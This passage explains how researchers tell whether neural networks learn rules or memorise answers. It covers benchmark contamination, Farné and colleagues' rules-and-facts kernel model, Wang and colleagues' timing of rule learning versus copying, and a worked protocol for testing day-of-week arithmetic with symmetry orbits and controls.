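A model can pass these tests because it was trained on the variants. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on GSM-Symbolic and notes that the dataset was public before the model's training cutoff, so high accuracy may reflect familiarity with the problems. A model familiar with the problems may still have learned a rule, because training on many versions of a problem can teach the general method.

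One response is to write new versions for every test. *GSM-SEM* (2026) does this by substantially changing a problem's story while keeping the final answer. Researchers don't have to work out new answers, but a model that recognises the original problem can still answer correctly from memory. Changing the numbers makes the memorised answer wrong, but it may also change the difficulty. *LPDS* (2026) raises the difficulty deliberately, using templates that preserve the problem's logic. Researchers can use both kinds of variant and check that the new numbers are about as large as the old ones.

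As in the experiments on arithmetic and graphs, a model can have low symmetry violation and still make the same mistake on every version of a problem. A model that subtracted the small kiwis in all 50 versions would be perfectly consistent, but all its answers would be wrong.

### A rule and its exceptions in one network

A language model can both reason and memorise, though people often use these tests to decide which of the two it does. English speakers do both when they form "jumped" by a rule and remember "went" as an exception. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses how one network can do both.

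In Farné and colleagues' model, each input is a long list of random numbers, and its label is +1 or −1. For most training inputs, the label follows a rule. It is +1 if a certain weighted sum of the numbers is positive, and −1 otherwise. For the remaining share ε, a coin toss decides the label, and these inputs with their labels are the facts. The training data don't mark which inputs follow the rule and which are facts. Farné and colleagues test the learner on the rule by giving it new inputs, and on the facts by checking whether it returns the random labels from training.

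A learner that can only compute a weighted sum has to compromise. If it finds the exact weights of the rule, it gets half the facts wrong. A kernel machine, which predicts from similarities to the training inputs, can avoid this if its measure of similarity has two parts:

K = μ₁² × ρ + μ⋆² × ρ².

Here ρ is the normalised overlap between two inputs, which is about 1 if they are identical and close to zero if they are unrelated. With 1,000 numbers per input, the overlap between unrelated inputs typically has a magnitude of about 0.03, and its square is about 0.001. The first part adds up weak similarities across many inputs, which lets the machine apply the rule to new ones. The second part is almost zero except when an input is compared with itself, so the machine can use it to store a correction for one training input with little effect on the others.

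For machines trained with squared error, the best ratio between the parts is

μ⋆²/μ₁² = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

This gives 0.94 if 10% of the labels are facts and 1.45 if 20% are, so more exceptions require a larger share of memory. In an example with 10% facts, a machine with the best ratio recalled every fact and misclassified 20.8% of new inputs, compared with 20.1% for the best possible learner of the rule. With much more data, however, the machine's error falls more slowly than the best learner's.

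Farné and colleagues also trained networks on photographs of cats and dogs with correct labels and 1,228 cars with random labels. They then froze each network's features and refitted only its last layer, with different penalties on large weights. With random features, the penalty that worked best for new cats and dogs produced a model that failed to reproduce many of the car labels. With the features of a trained four-layer network, the model with the best penalty reproduced all of them. The experiment does not show how training produces such features.

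The network that Doshi and colleagues trained on a set of sums, some with wrong answers, also combined a rule with memorised exceptions. Whether a model is using a rule or memory therefore has to be judged for particular inputs. For a mathematics problem, comparing the model's answers to equivalent versions gives a first indication.

| Original problem | New versions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
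| Right | All right | A general method, or practice on similar versions |
| Right | Mostly wrong | A memorised answer, or harder versions |
| Right or wrong | Some right, some wrong | An unreliable method |
| Wrong | All wrong in the same way | A consistent mistake |

Rule-following and copying can also develop at different times. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) trained networks to generate images of 36 black or white pixels. The pixels formed groups, and each group had to contain an even number of pixels of one colour. They measured how many generated images obeyed this rule and how many copied training images, then compared both figures with those expected by chance.

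With groups of three and 4,096 training images, a network learned the rule after about 10,000 steps and began to copy training images only after several hundred thousand, the opposite order from grokking. With groups of nine or more, networks never learned the rule within a million steps. The valid images they produced late in training were copies, apart from lucky guesses, so counting valid images alone would have suggested that the networks were learning the rule.

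### A protocol for one capability

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model can learn to add days in a seven-day week. They invent seven names for the days, so that the model can't have seen the questions before, and ask which day comes n days after a given one. With n from 0 to 99 and seven starting days, there are 700 questions.

1. **Choose the symmetry.** Starting one day later makes the answer one day later. The seven questions with the same n therefore form an orbit, and one answer determines the other six.
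2. **Hold out whole orbits.** The researchers train the model on all the questions for 80 values of n and test it on the other 20. If they held out 20% of the questions at random instead, almost every test question would have a version in the training set. A model that knew only the symmetry could then answer nearly all of them without having learned to add.
3. **Build a control without the rule.** For each n, the researchers draw a random number of days to move, and use it for every starting day. This task has the same symmetry, but nothing connects one value of n to another. No model can do better than chance on the held-out values, which is one in seven, or 14%.
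4. **Measure accuracy and symmetry violation together.** For each held-out n, the researchers convert the seven answers into the number of days moved. The violation is the share of the 21 pairs of answers that disagree. Random guessing gives 86% on average.

For n = 40, the correct move is five days, because 40 days is five weeks and five days. Three models might answer as follows.

| Days moved from each of the seven starting days | Accuracy | Violation |
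|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100% | 0% |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5, 5, 2, 5, 5, 1, 5 | 71% | 52% |

Over all the held-out values, high accuracy and low violation are good evidence that the model has learned to add days, provided that its accuracy on the control stays near chance (14%). If its accuracy on the control is clearly higher, information about the answers has leaked into the training. If violation is low but accuracy on the real task is near chance, the model has learned the symmetry but not the rule. If accuracy is near chance and violation is high, the model has probably just memorised its training answers.

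The 140 test questions provide less evidence than 140 independent questions would. A perfectly consistent model gets all seven questions for a given n right or all seven wrong, so it in effect takes only 20 independent tests. Guessing one move for each n would give an average accuracy of 14%, with a standard deviation of about eight points. The researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with different held-out values and a new random control each time. Długosz and colleagues grouped the versions of each mathematics problem for the same reason.

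Before attributing a failure to the model, researchers should check that the questions are clear and that the held-out numbers are no larger than those in training. They can check clarity by giving people the order of the days and asking them to answer some of the questions. To avoid holding out only larger numbers, they can choose the held-out values at random, but keep n = 1 in the training set to show the order of the days.

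To test whether a model has also memorised exceptions, researchers can give 28 of the 560 training questions a false answer, with no more than one for each n, and score these questions separately. A model that has learned only the rule will answer all 28 correctly, while a model that has also learned the exceptions will return the 28 false answers but still answer correctly for the other starting days with the same n.
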